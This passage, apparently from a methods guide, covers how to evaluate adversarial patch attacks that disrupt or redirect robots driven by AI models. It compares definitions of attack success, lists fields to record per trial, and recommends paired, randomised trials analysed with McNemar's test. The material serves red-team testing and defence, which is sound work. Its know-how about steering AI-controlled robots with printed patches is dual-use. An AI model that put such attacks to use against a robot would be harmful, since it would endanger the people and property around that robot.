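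Different definitions of success may explain much of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot fails to complete its task, which many disturbances can cause. Ye and colleagues require the robot to complete a specific alternative task, which takes a long series of precise movements. APRICOT's targeted and untargeted results differ in the same way. Fixed patches may therefore remain useful for testing whether an attacker can disrupt a robot long after they stop being useful for testing whether an attacker can control it.

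### What to record for each trial

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings, including any random seed | A patch may fail on a close variant of the model |
| Exact instruction | Rewording it can remove most of the effect |
| Starting positions of the robot and objects, with a layout identifier | Layouts used for optimisation can give higher success rates than new ones |
| Condition: no patch, control patch or attack | The robot may fail without an attack |
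| Patch and print identifiers, size and measured position | Moving a patch across the table can change the result more than its pattern does |
| Whether the robot completed the original task, the attacker's task or neither | "Not redirected" may mean that the robot worked normally or that it did nothing |
| Stages completed and type of failure | A single yes or no hides where the attack took effect |
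| Time limit, end time and any human intervention | A longer limit gives the robot more time to recover |
| Full video and every movement command, with times | Others can apply a different definition of success |

Recording the stages is worth the extra work. In one simulated test, Liu and colleagues put a patch under the second of two objects that the robot had to move. With one version of the patch, 290 of 300 trials failed, but in 253 of those the robot had already handled the first object correctly. A record of failures alone could not have shown that the disruption was linked to the object on top of the patch.

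Robot trials should also be paired where possible. The team can set up one layout and run it under every condition (no patch, a control patch and each attack) before moving to the next. Marks on the table or a projected outline help return objects to the same places. With paired results, McNemar's test can replace Fisher's, often with fewer trials, because difficult layouts affect every condition. The order of conditions should be randomized for each layout so that a gripper that loosens during the day doesn't make whichever patch comes last look more effective.
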